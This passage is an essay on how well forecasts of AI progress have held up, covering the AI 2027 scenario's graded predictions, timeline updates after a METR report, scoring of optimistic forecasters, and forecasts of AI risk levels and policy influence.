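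The individual predictions vary a lot in accuracy. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, so they could have chosen a flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%, while averaging over categories of prediction gives 58 to 66%. They put the lower figure in their headline and published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so readers can calculate other averages. They also reported that the length of coding task AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had shown readers. The two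 ratios differ because the graph contained an error.

Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It may deserve slightly more credit than its pace suggests, because it described the path its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

The project did less well at predicting how much AI would speed up AI research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly changed. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic, which the project took to imply that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of the project's model, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher"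 in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

### What explains the differences?

That change of mind is the closest thing in this record to an experiment. The project had nearly the same forecasters and the same published model in August and November, and the forecasters say METR's report was the largest single influence in between. Private information from inside one company can evidently change a forecast a lot, even when outsiders learn only the conclusion. But the comparison doesn't show whether forecasters do better by publishing their own reasons, because these forecasters were equally open both times.

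In other cases, too many factors vary together. Company leaders had the best inside knowledge, but they were also raising money and so had an interest in making AI sound imminent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent claims, marks three of their predictions for 2025 as misses: that AI would write 90% of code, that agents would join the workforce, and that AI would be smarter than any human. This conflicts less with Todd's verdict than it appears to, because the website records whether something happened by the predicted date, while Todd judges how late it was.

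Fast progress also makes optimists look like good forecasters, whether or not they know anything. Suppose Ana honestly reports the 25% or 75% that her signal implies, while a company leader has no signal and always forecasts 80%. Her average Brier score is 0.1875 whether or not the event happens. His is 0.04 when it does and 0.64 when it doesn't. He will score better whenever more than about three-quarters of the questions resolve yes. That is quite possible over 18 months if one underlying trend decides most of the answers, as one national swing did in the presidential contests of 2024.

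As for publishing reasons, the people who explained themselves at greatest length, Todd and the AI Futures Project, were among the closest. But both already expected fast progress, and someone who thinks the world is about to change has more reason to write a long article about it. The volunteers, most of whom wrote nothing, got FrontierMath almost exactly right, with a median of 40% for the end of 2025 against an outcome of 40.7%. Todd made his forecast of 32% for a year later than that, and he made it months after they had made theirs. (The two surveys may have counted different scores.)

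Listening to others can also make a good forecaster worse. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would do that year, giving half of them an 80% chance and half a 20% chance. Several people whose views she respects told her that she was probably somewhat too bullish. By August, she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, so moving towards their view would have made her forecasts less accurate. Maths was furthest ahead, while planning a wedding for 100 guests was still well out of reach.

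### Predicting abilities and warning of harm

Forecasting harm is a separate matter, and there is little evidence of how well people do it. The volunteers estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, but only 30% for an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened. Some volunteers had expected companies to avoid reporting such increases, and many doubted that models could give much useful help to people without expert training.

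Specialists also underestimated AI progress. In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold in biology no sooner than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The study's 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought that recent abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. The forecast about AI's abilities proved wrong, but a single epidemic, or a few years without one, would not be enough to score the forecast about epidemic risk.

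We can't yet use people's accuracy in forecasting AI abilities to decide whose warnings to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The volunteers who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later, with no reliable difference.

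### Did anyone act on the forecasts?

The volunteers overestimated how much the public would care. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

Some forecasts have nonetheless reached people in power. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. METR's measurement also reached Liam Byrne, who asked Anthropic for the full report within a month.

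In both cases a decision-maker paid attention, but it is hard to find a public case in which a forecast of AI progress changed a law or a company's plans. The CDC, by contrast, changed what it told the public when the COVID-19 forecasts it had asked for began to score worse. It could check those forecasts every week.
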